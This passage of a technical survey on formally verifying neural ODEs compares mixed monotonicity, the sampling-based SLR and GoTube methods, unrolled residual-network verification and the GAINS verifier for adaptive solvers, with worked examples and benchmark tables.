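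Whether TNODEV's speed is an advantage depends on how many boxes the proof needs. CORA took 25 seconds for the spiral, enough time for 83 TNODEV calls at 0.30 seconds each. Splitting each side of a square into nine pieces uses 81 of those calls. If the final widths shrink in proportion, this more than compensates for a fourfold excess. With five states, nine pieces per side would make 59,049 boxes.

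### Why more dimensions defeat splitting

The sensitivity rule helps when a few coordinates cause most of the excess. If instead n inputs contribute equally to the width of a bound, halving the ranges of k of them produces 2^k boxes and narrows the bound by a fraction of only k/(2n). For an image with 784 uncertain pixels, halving the ranges of 20 pixels would produce over a million boxes and narrow the bound by 1.3%. Narrowing it by half would require halving every pixel's range, which makes 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

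On the MNIST classifiers, TNODEV's closed-form boxes verified more than half of the images at a radius of half a grey level but almost none at a full grey level. Halving every pixel's range would reduce the larger radius to the smaller one, but it would take 10^236 boxes per image. Some pixels surely matter more than others, so a good rule for choosing which ones to split would need fewer boxes.

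Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, nevertheless recommends the interval approach for "high-dimensional and real-time" verification. The short running times support its real-time use, but recommending it for high-dimensional problems seems premature, given that mixed monotonicity verified none of the MNIST images when all pixels could change. Although a single call scales well with the number of states, the bound it produces is of little use if it is too loose to prove anything and splitting cannot tighten it enough.

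### The tube and the solver

The speed of mixed monotonicity also depends on whether the timing includes the tube for its first step, which comes from CORA, the slowest tool in the comparison. Sayed and colleagues' list of the work in one call includes the Jacobian bounds, the assembly of the shifts and the integration of the doubled system, but not the tube. With the naive and sensitivity rules, the full loop took between 3.1 and 3.8 seconds per iteration on the nonlinear spiral and the attractor, about ten times as long as a single call in the speed test. Computing the tubes may account for much of the extra time, although starting the parallel workers also takes time.

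CORA's tube can be fairly loose because it is used only to bound the Jacobian. In a linear system, its width has no effect on the result. In a tanh network, a tube that is too wide makes the signs of more Jacobian entries uncertain, which enlarges the shifts and therefore the final box. If CORA's enclosure blows up before time T, mixed monotonicity has no useful Jacobian bounds. The method therefore shares some of the limits of the zonotope methods, as well as their running time.

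The last step has a different weakness. TNODEV uses an ordinary numerical solver, and the solver's error can move the bounds inwards. For dx/dt = −x with starting states in [1, 2], ten Euler steps of size 0.1 multiply both ends by 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 and give [0.349, 0.697]. The true interval reaches up to 0.736, so the computed interval leaves out reachable states. A good adaptive solver would leave out far less.

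This gap looks easier to fix than the wrapping effect. The doubled system starts from a single point, the pair of corners, so a validated integrator like that of Zhang and Yap would only have to enclose one trajectory, rather than those from a wide set of starting points, and add the resulting error to the two bounds.

### Sorting plankton images

The most practical use of this line of work so far is on an underwater vehicle. Sayed, Meyer and colleagues built a neural ODE classifier for pictures from SilCam, a camera that photographs small particles in the water (*Robustness Verification of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle-based Plankton Classifier*, 2026). Ordinary convolutional classifiers often make mistakes on these pictures because of noise and non-biological objects, so marine biologists have to check the results by hand. In an earlier plan for the project, Sayed gave copepods (tiny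 crustaceans) and bubbles as the example classes.

The study used reachability analysis to verify the model's robustness to environmental perturbations. It proposes the verifier as an automatic filter that separates images with a stable classification from ambiguous ones, so that biologists have fewer to check. A loose bound does less harm here than in a safety proof, because an "unknown" on a robust image takes up some of a biologist's time but puts nobody at risk. The filter can still pass a wrong label, since the verifier may well certify an image of a bubble that the classifier confidently mistakes for a copepod.

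## Sampling-based enclosures: SLR and GoTube

Zonotopes, stars and mixed monotonicity move a whole set through the flow. A simulation moves a single point, which has no width and so avoids wrapping, but any finite number of trajectories leaves gaps. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) covers these gaps with local bounds, with a small probability of error that the user chooses. Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed SLR in the same paper in which they call deterministic methods impractical because of wrapping.

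### Reachability as a maximisation

SLR starts from a ball with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. At a chosen time t, it encloses the reachable set in an ellipsoid centred on Φ_t(x₀), the state that x₀ has reached by then. The derivative of the flow at x₀ determines the ellipsoid's shape, so only its size is unknown:

δ = max ‖Φ_t(x) − Φ_t(x₀)‖ over all x in the starting ball,

where the norm weights the directions so that the ellipsoid counts as a ball. Because the flow maps boundary to boundary, the maximum lies on the ball's surface, and SLR searches only there.

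Suppose that the search has produced some trajectories, and that m is the largest distance from the centre's trajectory so far. The user sets a tolerance μ > 1, and SLR tries to show that no trajectory ends farther away than μm. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random point x on the surface and simulate it. If an earlier cap (step 3) already covers x, skip step 2.
2. Climb from x to a local maximum of the distance by following the gradient.
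3. Draw a cap around each point visited, within which every trajectory provably ends at a distance of at most μm. If m has grown, enlarge the old caps.
4. Compute the probability that some cap contains the worst starting point. Stop when it reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the error probability that the user allows.

The gradient in step 2 requires the derivative of the flow, a matrix F that shows how a small change in the starting point changes the state at time t. It obeys the variational equation

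dF/dt = J(x(t)) F, with F(0) = I,

where J is the Jacobian of f. SLR solves this equation forwards together with the trajectory. Gruenbacher and colleagues say that this halves the time of the usual method for training neural ODEs, which needs a second pass backwards.

The caps in step 3 use a local Lipschitz constant λ, an upper bound on the norm of F near x. Moving the starting point by r changes the final distance by at most λr. If x itself ends at distance d(x), the cap can therefore have radius

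r = (μm − d(x)) / λ.

With m = 0.5, μ = 1.1 and λ = 6, a sample that ends at distance 0.25 gets a cap of radius 0.05, while the cap for the farthest sample, at distance 0.5, has a radius of about 0.008.

The final ellipsoid has radius μm. (The paper's pseudocode returns m without the factor μ, but the theorem covers only μm.)

### Where the wrapping goes

SLR solves a new maximisation from the original ball for every time point, so an enclosure that is too large at one time does not enlarge later ones. In the rotation example, every point on the surface of a ball of radius 0.05 stays 0.05 from the centre's trajectory. With μ = 1.1, the enclosure has radius 0.055 after one turn and after a hundred. Repeated boxing would inflate 0.05 to about 27 in one turn.

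SLR can still suffer from the wrapping effect because it bounds λ by solving the variational equation in interval arithmetic. Wrapping loosens this bound, which shrinks the caps, so SLR needs more samples and runs longer, but the final ellipsoid does not grow. If the bound on λ is ten times too large, the caps become ten times smaller in every direction, and covering the surface of an n-dimensional ball requires about 10^(n−1) times as many of them.

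### How many samples

Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that SLR needs at most on the order of

−ln γ · (δ₀/r)^(2n)

iterations per time point, where n is the number of states and r the smallest possible cap radius. A stricter confidence level takes little extra work, since going from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the count. The dimension is in the exponent. The paper also gives a more exact formula, in which the exponent is n − 1. For caps half as wide as the starting ball, δ₀/r = 2, the two give:

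| States | (δ₀/r)^(2n) | Exact formula at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 28 |
| 12 | about 17 million | about 114,000 |
| 676 | 2^1352, or about 10^407 | about 10^215 |

The smallest convolutional digit classifier that NNVODE verified has 676 states. Neither number of simulations is conceivable.

A ratio of 2 also requires a loose tolerance, μ ≥ 1.5, because no trajectory can end farther from the centre than λδ₀, so the smallest caps have a radius of at most (μ − 1)δ₀. For the more useful μ = 1.1, the ratio is at least 10, and the exact formula gives about 4 trillion samples for 12 states.

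The paper nevertheless says that SLR "scales up to large-scale, real-life Neural ODEs". It contains no experiments, and its complexity section gives a running time that grows exponentially with the dimension. The claim holds for long time horizons, because errors do not accumulate over time, but not for high-dimensional systems.

### What GoTube changed

Most of the same group then implemented SLR and replaced it with GoTube. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) reports that SLR's running time exploded even on the Dubins car, a simple model of a car steering in the plane. The paper attributes this to the interval bounds on λ, the gradient search and simulating so many starting points.

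GoTube drops the interval arithmetic. It computes the norm of F exactly where it has a sample and estimates from pairs of samples how quickly this norm changes between them. A high quantile Δλ of these rates, with a statistical safety margin, replaces the guaranteed bound. The cap radius r then solves

λr + Δλ r² = μm − d(x),

where λ is now the value at the sample itself. GoTube also drops the gradient search and draws more samples instead, which a graphics processor can simulate in parallel. When it moves to the next time point, it continues the trajectories it already has. This causes no wrapping, because they are still single points.

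The paper compares the average volume of the enclosures with those of deterministic tools. One of them, LRT-NG, comes from the same group and bounds the variational equation with intervals. All GoTube results here are for μ = 1.1 and 99% confidence:

| Benchmark | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (chemical oscillator) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
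| Robot arm | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dubins car | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| Cardiac cell | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cartpole, first neural controller | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | failed | failed | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Cartpole, second neural controller | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ |

Results on the classical systems are mixed. GoTube's volume on the cartpole is about 9,000 times smaller than LRT-NG's with the first controller and about three million times smaller with the second, but volume exaggerates differences in 12 dimensions. Even with the second controller, LRT-NG's enclosure is only about 3.5 times as wide as GoTube's.

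GoTube's results over longer time horizons are more impressive. With the second controller, LRT-NG produced a tube for 1 second of simulated time but blew up over a 10-second horizon. GoTube completed the 10 seconds at 95% confidence. On the Dubins car, the deterministic tubes blew up at about 20 seconds, while GoTube reached 40 seconds with 20,000 samples in an hour. It also handled a neural oscillator with 16 states, on which the other tools failed. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the horizon but, according to the paper, still grows exponentially with the dimension.

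Deterministic tools soon closed some of this gap. In the comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, two of them followed the cartpole for 2 time units, both faster than GoTube. Deterministic methods can now use parallel hardware too. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a deterministic engine that runs on a graphics processor and tests it on 128 starting sets.

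### A gap in the stopping rule

GoTube finished the 12-state cartpole within its one-hour limit, although the exact formula requires trillions of samples at μ = 1.1. This is probably because of how the method computes its confidence. Both papers take each cap's share of the surface as the probability that it contains the worst starting point, and multiply as though a cap's size were independent of its position. But the caps are smallest around the trajectories that go farthest, and the worst point is usually near those. If μm is still below the true maximum, no cap can contain the worst point, but the computed confidence still rises with every sample.

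A linear example with 12 state variables shows how large the error can be. The flow preserves the first coordinate and shrinks the other eleven almost to zero, and distance is Euclidean. The worst starting points are the two where the first coordinate is ±δ₀. With μ = 1.1, the enclosure is large enough only if some sample's first coordinate is at least 91% of δ₀ in absolute value, which happens about once in 60,000 draws. After 10,000 samples, the formula gives a confidence of almost 100%, but the enclosure is large enough in only about 15% of runs. SLR's gradient search would lead directly to a worst point here, but GoTube has no such search.

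Using the smallest possible cap for every sample, as the proof of the iteration bound does, would fix the rule, but it would again require trillions of samples.

The confidence for a whole tube can also be lower than the level 1 − γ for each time point, although the SLR paper states that this level holds for the tube as well. If the errors at different times are independent, 50 time points at 95% each give the tube a confidence of only 0.95^50, or about 8%. The example run that Gruenbacher and colleagues publish with GoTube's code uses 50 time points at 95%, though its errors are probably correlated because the time points share samples. Setting γ to 0.001 per time point would restore 95% for the tube, and by the iteration bound this takes only 2.3 times as many samples. The tube also covers only the chosen times, not the intervals between them. Neither problem matters for a classifier, which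 uses only the final state.

### What a probabilistic enclosure is worth

Neubauer (2023), who was first author of both papers under an earlier name, defends the statistical approach in *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*. She argues that a deterministic tube that is far too wide can show a crash for a car that never crashes, which doesn't help in deciding whether to use the controller. In her Dubins car example, LRT-NG's tube overlaps an unsafe region that none of the sampled trajectories enters, while GoTube's tube avoids it. She also states that LRT-NG guarantees safety, while SLR and GoTube guarantee it only with a certain confidence.

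An enclosure that is too wide only leads to an "unknown" result, but one that is too narrow can certify an unsafe model. The randomness in SLR and GoTube comes only from their sampling, since the neural ODE is deterministic. If an unlucky run misses a violating trajectory, that trajectory still exists every time the model runs, and an attacker can search for it.

Random sampling is especially poor at finding the errors an attacker looks for. In a 676-dimensional ball, for example, a classifier might err wherever the first coordinate exceeds half the radius. This region makes up about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the ball's surface. No feasible number of random samples would hit it, but an attack that follows the gradient reaches it almost at once.

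Sampling can answer the weaker question of how often a random perturbation changes the output, in any dimension. If 10,000 independent samples contain no error, then with 99% confidence errors make up less than 0.05% of the inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to 38 stacked-layer networks with up to 50 million hidden units, and obtained results for larger networks and perturbations on which the deterministic verifier ERAN was inconclusive. Such results are useful evidence about sensor noise but do not certify robustness, because the remaining 0.05% may contain every input an attacker would choose.

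*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) has since applied GoTube's tubes to a task that can tolerate mistakes. It trains a controller to imitate an expert and uses a tube around the expert's trajectories to decide which of the two has control. When the state strays too far from the tube's centre, the expert takes over until the state is well inside again. The paper sets γ to 0.2, for a nominal confidence of only 80%. On simulated pendulums and walking robots, control switched between learner and expert less often than with an earlier method that trains a separate network to make this decision. An inaccurate tube makes the expert take over more often than necessary if it is slightly too narrow, or ends the training too early if it is too wide.

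## Verifying a residual network in place of the neural ODE

A neural ODE with a fixed-step solver computes the same function as a residual network with shared weights. Each Euler step of length h applies the same block, x + h f(x). A Runge–Kutta step evaluates f several times and adds a weighted sum of the results to the state, which ordinary layers with skip connections can also do. One can therefore unroll the solver and use an existing verifier. Zeqiri and colleagues, whose own method is for adaptive solvers, agree that this works for fixed steps.

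Verifying the residual network is the right approach if the certificate only has to cover the deployed computation and the solver and its step length never change. There is then no truncation error to bound, so f may contain ReLUs. But the unrolled network is deep, and bounds loosen with depth.

### What the extra depth costs

The same problem arises in verifying recurrent networks, which apply one block repeatedly to their own output. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) reports that unrolling a network with n memory units over t time steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons. Because complete verification gets exponentially harder as networks grow, the paper describes unrolling as practical only for small networks and few steps.

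The number of steps makes the problem hard even when the block is tiny. Bournez and colleagues study a fixed ReLU block N with at most four neurons per layer and ask whether any starting state in a box reaches a target region within K steps. This is NP-complete if K is written in unary, as a row of K marks. If K is written in binary, where 30 digits are enough for a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. The result also covers Euler's method, because an Euler step of length 1 with f(x) = N(x) − x gives N(x).

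Linear bounds avoid the exponential growth. CROWN bounds each layer with a backward pass through all earlier layers, so its running time grows with the square of the depth. Fingerhut and colleagues measured 13.7 milliseconds for networks with four layers and 53.8 for networks with eight, about four times as long. Twenty fourth-order Runge–Kutta steps contain 80 copies of f, so bounding them should take about 6,400 times as long as bounding one copy. If one copy takes 10 milliseconds, all 80 take about a minute, which is often acceptable.

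Loose bounds are the more serious problem. In the same test, CROWN's output ranges were 1.13 times as wide as the sampled ranges with four layers and 1.26 times as wide with eight. α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds, stayed within 0.3% of the sampled widths at both depths but took about 80 times as long. These networks had a single input and far fewer layers than an unrolled solver.

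With plain boxes, the wrapping effect returns, even if the network pulls all states together. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds a disturbance of size at most ε. The true states never get farther than 4.7ε from the origin, but the box has a half-width of 93ε after 20 steps and keeps growing. Without the disturbance, this is Euler's method with h = 0.1 for a damped rotation, dx/dt = −4x + 6y and dy/dt = −6x − 4y. Xie and Alanwar also prove that boxes lose no precision from step to step if the matrix of every step has only nonnegative entries, but a trained network will rarely satisfy this.

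Linear bounds are exact for that example because it contains no activation functions. With activations, each step adds a relaxation error. Lin and Hong (2026) report in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that these errors accumulate over time until linear methods fail to certify inputs that are robust. To counter this, they split the input intervals of neurons at zero, but only at the time steps that contribute most to the property being verified. This certified more inputs on image and pen-stroke benchmarks.

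*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) unrolls a physical system together with the neural network that controls it. Each step has the form of an Euler step with a bounded disturbance. The method propagates linear bounds through all steps at once, which preserves the dependencies between states at different times, and uses branch and bound to split both neurons and intermediate states. The same approach should work for an unrolled neural ODE.

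### A proof for one step length

A certificate for the unrolled network proves nothing about the exact flow or about the same f with another step length, however tight its bounds. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) show that trained models can depend heavily on the solver. They trained neural ODEs with Euler's method and with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic tasks, then tested them with other step lengths and solvers. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more accurate solver. On one synthetic task, the trajectories computed with steps of 1/8 crossed, which is impossible for a flow, while those computed with steps of 1/256 did not.

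In a model trained with coarse steps, the weights have adapted to the solver's errors. Only the unrolled network is then worth certifying, since the exact flow classifies badly. Ott and colleagues also found a critical step length for each dataset, below which the test accuracy no longer depended on the solver. But two solvers with the same test accuracy can still lead to different classifications somewhere in the box around an input.

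To carry a proof over, the verifier needs a bound on the distance between the two models. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) derives one for Euler's method that is proportional to the step length. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* gives an explicit formula. For N steps over unit time with shared weights, the distance is at most

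(e^L − 1) / (2NL) · M,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f and M is the largest norm of J(x) f(x) along the trajectories, with J the Jacobian of f. For L = 5 and 20 steps, this is 0.74M. Bringing it down to 0.01M takes almost 1,500 steps.

### The remainder as a set

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the distance between a neural ODE at time 1 and a single residual block u + f(u), which is one Euler step of length 1. The block's error is the truncation error of that step. For the trajectory x that starts at u, it is

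e(u) = Φ₁(u) − (u + f(u)) = ½ J(x(s)) f(x(s)), for some s between 0 and 1.

The value of s is unknown, but x(s) lies in the reachable tube, so the error is at most half the largest value of J(x) f(x) over the tube. Sayed and colleagues keep more information than this one number by enclosing all values of ½ J(x) f(x) over the tube in a set E.

The paper uses a single time s for the whole vector, whereas Taylor's theorem gives a separate s for each coordinate. This doesn't matter if E is convex, because the error is a weighted average of ½ J(x) f(x) along the trajectory, and a convex set contains all weighted averages of its points.

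A proof can now pass from one model to the other. Write A + B for the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. Then

- the reachable set of the neural ODE lies in (outputs of the block) + E, and
- the outputs of the block lie in (reachable set of the neural ODE) + (−E), where −E contains the negatives of all points in E.

If the enlarged set lies inside the safe set, the property holds for the other model too. If not, the result is "unknown". Over-approximations of the outputs and of the reachable set are enough for this check.

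The equation dx/dt = −x with starting states in [0.9, 1.1] illustrates both directions. The block computes x − x = 0 for every input. The true reachable set at time 1 is about [0.331, 0.405], so the block is a poor approximation. Since J = −1, J(x) f(x) = x. The tube is [0.331, 1.1], and halving its endpoints gives E = [0.166, 0.55].

Verifying the block in place of the neural ODE gives the enlarged set {0} + E = [0.166, 0.55]. This contains the true set and is enough to prove, for example, that x(1) ≤ 0.6. But it is about five times as wide as the true set, and its lower bound is too low to prove that x(1) ≥ 0.2, which is also true. Verifying the neural ODE in place of the block gives the enlarged set [0.331, 0.405] + [−0.55, −0.166] = [−0.219, 0.239]. This contains the block's only output, zero, but has a width of 0.458.

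Most of the excess comes from not knowing s, so a smaller perturbation radius hardly helps. Even for the single starting state 1, the tube runs from 0.368 to 1 and the method gives the range [0.184, 0.5] for x(1), so splitting the input set cannot remove this excess either.

### The fixed-point attractor

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on one model, the five-state attractor, whose dynamics are f(x) = τx + W tanh(x) with τ = −10⁻⁶. The inputs form a box that extends about 10% around its centre in each coordinate. The property requires the first two states to end in [0.2, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.85]. CORA enclosed the tube in 20 zonotopes, one for each part of the time interval. The researchers enclosed the values of ½ J(x) f(x) over each zonotope and took the box around all the results as E. No coordinate of E exceeded 0.064 in absolute value.

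With this E, they proved the property in both directions. The error term was necessary because some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the enclosure of the block's outputs.

They compared E with the earlier bound, which for a single block is (e^L − 1)/L times the largest absolute value in E. For L = 3.62 the factor is about 10, so the earlier bound is 0.64. With a bound this large, the enlarged sets extended outside the safe set and both proofs failed.

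The new bound is smaller by a factor of about 28 per dimension on average. Sayed later described it as about 16 million times smaller, which is the ratio of volumes in five dimensions. A factor of 10 per dimension comes from removing (e^L − 1)/L, and the rest comes from replacing the box E with a cube centred on zero. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because (e^L − 1)/L accounts for errors that grow during later steps. A single block has no later steps, so the factor could also be dropped when applying the older argument here.

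The example suits a one-step approximation because the model's state barely changes. With the published weights, the first two state variables change at rates of only about −0.10 and −0.24 at the centre of the input box.

Verifying a neural ODE through the residual block still requires analysing the neural ODE, because the error term needs a tube of it. Sayed and colleagues' description of the method, as a way to verify either model by running verification tools only on the other, is therefore not quite accurate in this direction. A tool that can enclose the tube up to time 1 can also enclose the final states, so going through the residual block saves little computation unless a tube that is much easier to compute is good enough. On the attractor, a crude box is easy to find because tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no state can move much more than 3.6 by time 1. But multiplying this speed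 by the Lipschitz constant and halving the product gives an error bound of about 6.6, about a hundred times the value from CORA's tube.

The reverse direction has a clearer use because it lets a tool for differential equations verify a residual block, though verifiers for stacked-layer networks can already verify such blocks directly, without an error term.

### When the error term is too large

The method is useful only if the safety margin is larger than the error term, which quickly becomes too large when the dynamics are strong. Take dx/dt = −5x with the single starting state 1. The true final state is 0.007, while the residual block gives 1 − 5 = −4. The error term is 12.5x for some x between 0.007 and 1, so the enclosure of x(1) is [−3.9, 8.5]. The method therefore cannot determine the sign of the output, although the model shrinks every perturbation by a factor of 148.

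A longer time horizon also increases the error term. The theorem covers only a final time of 1, but replacing f with T f rescales any other final time T to 1. This multiplies J(x) f(x) by T², so doubling the time makes the error term at least four times as large.

In a classifier, the errors of all states also add up in the margin. If each of 676 states has an error of up to 0.01 and a coefficient of size 0.1 in the margin, only margins above 0.68 are sure to stay positive. Sayed and colleagues did not test a classifier. A single Euler step may well be too inaccurate for image classifiers, since the solvers in the experiments of Dupont and colleagues sometimes evaluated f more than 1,000 times.

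More steps reduce the error, since a step of length h has the remainder ½h² J(x) f(x). For dx/dt = −x with starting states in [0.9, 1.1], two steps of length ½ narrow the enclosure from [0.166, 0.55] to about [0.298, 0.430]. This is the validated Euler method, which must enclose every step and carry the excess forward. Akinwande and colleagues include a disturbance in each step that could account for the remainder. If the disturbance's range contains all values of ½h J(x) f(x) during the step, a proof for the unrolled system also covers the exact flow. They treat the discrete system as the model and do not use the disturbance this way.

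The theorem also assumes that f is continuously differentiable and does not depend on time. Sayed and colleagues expect that bounded derivatives would be enough, which would admit ReLU. Time dependence matters more, because ordinary residual networks have different weights in every block. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* gives an example in which N blocks each add θ²/N to the state, with the weight θ alternating between 1 and −1. Starting from zero, the network outputs exactly 1. If a neural ODE interpolates linearly between these weights, its weight repeatedly passes through zero and it outputs 1/3. The two outputs differ by 2/3 at every depth, so a proof about this neural ODE would be of little use for the network.

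## GAINS: certifying the solver together with the model

Unrolling does not work for an adaptive solver because one box of inputs can lead to infinitely many step sequences. GAINS, the verifier that Zeqiri and colleagues presented in 2023, modifies the solver to restrict its step lengths to a coarse grid. This leaves finitely many step sequences, which GAINS then bounds together.

### Every input has its own steps

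To see how the input changes an adaptive solver's steps, take dx/dt = −x with starting states between 0.9 and 1.1 and a first step of h = 1/2. Of the solver's two methods, Euler's gives 0.5x, and Heun's, a second-order scheme, gives 0.625x. They differ by 0.125x. Dividing this by the tolerance, here also 0.125, gives the normalised error estimate δ = x. If δ is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back and tries a shorter one. In both cases the new step length is

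h δ^(−1/p),

where p is the order of the method. With p = 2, the new length can be anything from 0.477 to 0.527, and no two starting states in the interval get the same one. After another step, the time that the solver has reached varies continuously too.

Zeqiri and colleagues tested how easily a small perturbation changes the solver's steps in a trained classifier. They attacked their modified solver, which can only halve, keep or double its step, because almost any change of input slightly alters the step lengths of an ordinary adaptive solver. The attack uses PGD to push the error estimates of the first two steps towards the nearest threshold at which the solver would act differently. It runs seven variants of 100 iterations each and succeeds if any of them changes the step sequence. The table gives the success rate on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, averaged over several training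 runs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial, at 0.11 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Certified, at 0.11 | 73.4% | 86.3% | 95.5% |
| Certified, at 0.22 | 65.2% | 75.3% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, did not make the solver's steps any more stable. A verifier that assumed the solver takes the same steps for every perturbed image as for the original would therefore analyse the wrong computation for some inputs in nearly every box.

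However, a changed step sequence does not have to change the class. For the model with certified training at 0.11, GAINS proved 89.0% of the images robust at ε = 0.1. The attack changed the steps on 73.4% of the images, so at least 62% were both open to a change in steps and proven robust.

Other attacks exploit the same dependence to slow the model down. *AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches for small perturbations that make the solver do more work, and reports efficiency losses of up to 335%. (This presumably measures extra computation, since efficiency cannot fall by more than 100%.) The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that the attack minimises the step sizes while penalising the distance from the original image. A robustness certificate does not rule this out, because an attack can lengthen the computation without changing the predicted class. But GAINS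 could also bound the computation as a by-product, since it enumerates all step sequences that might occur, including the longest.

### Halve, keep or double

Zeqiri and colleagues call their modification a controlled adaptive solver. It takes an existing adaptive method and an integer factor α > 1, and replaces the continuous update of the step length with three cases:

- If δ ≤ α^(−p), accept the step and multiply the next step length by α.
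- If α^(−p) < δ ≤ 1, accept the step and keep the length.
- If δ > 1, reject the step, divide the length by α and try again.

All the experiments use α = 2 and dopri5, a popular fifth-order method, so the first threshold is 1/32. Doubling the step of a fifth-order method multiplies the error estimate by roughly 2⁵ = 32, so the solver lengthens its step only when the longer step is also likely to be accepted.

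In the example with dx/dt = −x, starting states up to 1 now keep the step of 1/2, and larger ones use 1/4. There are now two cases instead of a continuum, but the output still jumps between them. If the final time is 1/2, the starting state 1 takes one Heun step and ends at 0.625, while 1.001 takes two steps of 1/4 and ends at 0.611. The larger input gives a smaller output, which is impossible under the exact flow in one dimension. A verifier for this solver has to cover both sides of the jump.

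Solvers normally compute the length of the first step from the input, so the controlled solver needs a separate rule for it. During training, it keeps a running average of the first step lengths, and at test time it uses that average as the first step length for every input. It also shortens the last step to land exactly on the final time and enforces a minimum step length, which was 0.02 in the experiments.

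These restrictions only slightly impair the solver. The grid always contains a step length within a factor α of the one the original solver would use, so the controlled solver needs at most about α times as many steps. On trained image classifiers, it tended to take more steps than dopri5 at the same tolerance, but its error was smaller for a given number of steps. Zeqiri and colleagues state that the two solvers' accuracies overlap within one standard deviation in every setting. However, the ranges narrowly fail to overlap for standard training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where accuracy was 90.3 ± 0.4% with the ordinary solver and 88.6 ± 1.2% with the controlled one. With three runs each, this is weak evidence of a real difference.

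### One graph for all step sequences

With three possible outcomes per step, there are still 3^k possible sequences after k steps, or 59,049 after ten. GAINS builds a graph to avoid following each sequence separately. Each node is a pair (t, h) of the current time and the next step length, with a box containing all states the solver can have there. Each edge is a possible solver step. When two sequences arrive at the same time with the same step length, GAINS merges them into one node and enlarges its box to cover both.

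To process a node, GAINS applies one solver step to the whole box. A step is only a weighted sum of evaluations of f, so ordinary interval bounds are enough. These bounds also give an interval for δ, and GAINS adds an edge for every case of the update rule that this interval allows.

Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate this with a first step of 1/2, α = 2 and a final time of 1. At (0, 1/2), the bounds on δ allow the solver to accept or reject the step. Accepting leads to (1/2, 1/2) and rejecting to (0, 1/4). At (0, 1/4), the solver certainly accepts, but it may or may not double the step, which gives (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). Suppose that the same holds from then on: the solver may accept or reject a step of 1/2, and always accepts a step of 1/4. The graph is then complete after seven solver steps:

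| Node processed | Possible outcomes | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | accept, reject | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | accept, reject | (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | accept, reject | (1, 0), (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | accept | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | accept | (1, 0) |

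The step after (1/4, 1/2) would overshoot the final time, so the solver clips it to 1/4. The pair (1, 0) marks the end.

Nine routes lead through this graph, and bounding each one separately would take 43 solver steps. GAINS needs fewer because routes meet at nodes such as (1/2, 1/2), which the solver can reach with one step of 1/2 or two steps of 1/4. GAINS always processes the node with the earliest time next, choosing the one with the longest step if several share that time. Accepted steps lead to later times and rejected ones to shorter steps, so no new route can reach a node after GAINS has processed it.

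Merging loses some precision because the results of one long step and two short ones differ slightly, and the merged box has to contain both. GAINS also sends the entire box along every edge, including inputs for which the solver would take a different edge, and this loosens the bounds further. Loose bounds on δ can create edges that no input takes. The wrapping effect also remains, since each node stores a box.

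### Writing a maximum as a ReLU

Linear bounds reduce these losses, as they do for stacked layers. After building the graph, GAINS substitutes linear bounds backwards from the end node along every incoming edge until the bounds depend only on the starting state.

A new difficulty appears at nodes with two or three successors. Each successor passes back its own linear bound on the same output, and the solver may follow any of them, so a valid upper bound must lie above them all. Suppose that a state z ranges over [−1, 1], and that the two routes give

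y ≤ 1 + 0.2z and y ≤ 0.9 + 0.6z.

Keeping both would double the number of bounds at every split. The best single replacement is the linear function that lies above both and encloses the smallest volume. A linear program can find it, but needs a constraint for each corner of the box. The classifiers in the experiments have an ODE block with 512 states, so the box has about 10^154 corners.

Zeqiri and colleagues instead use the identity

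max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

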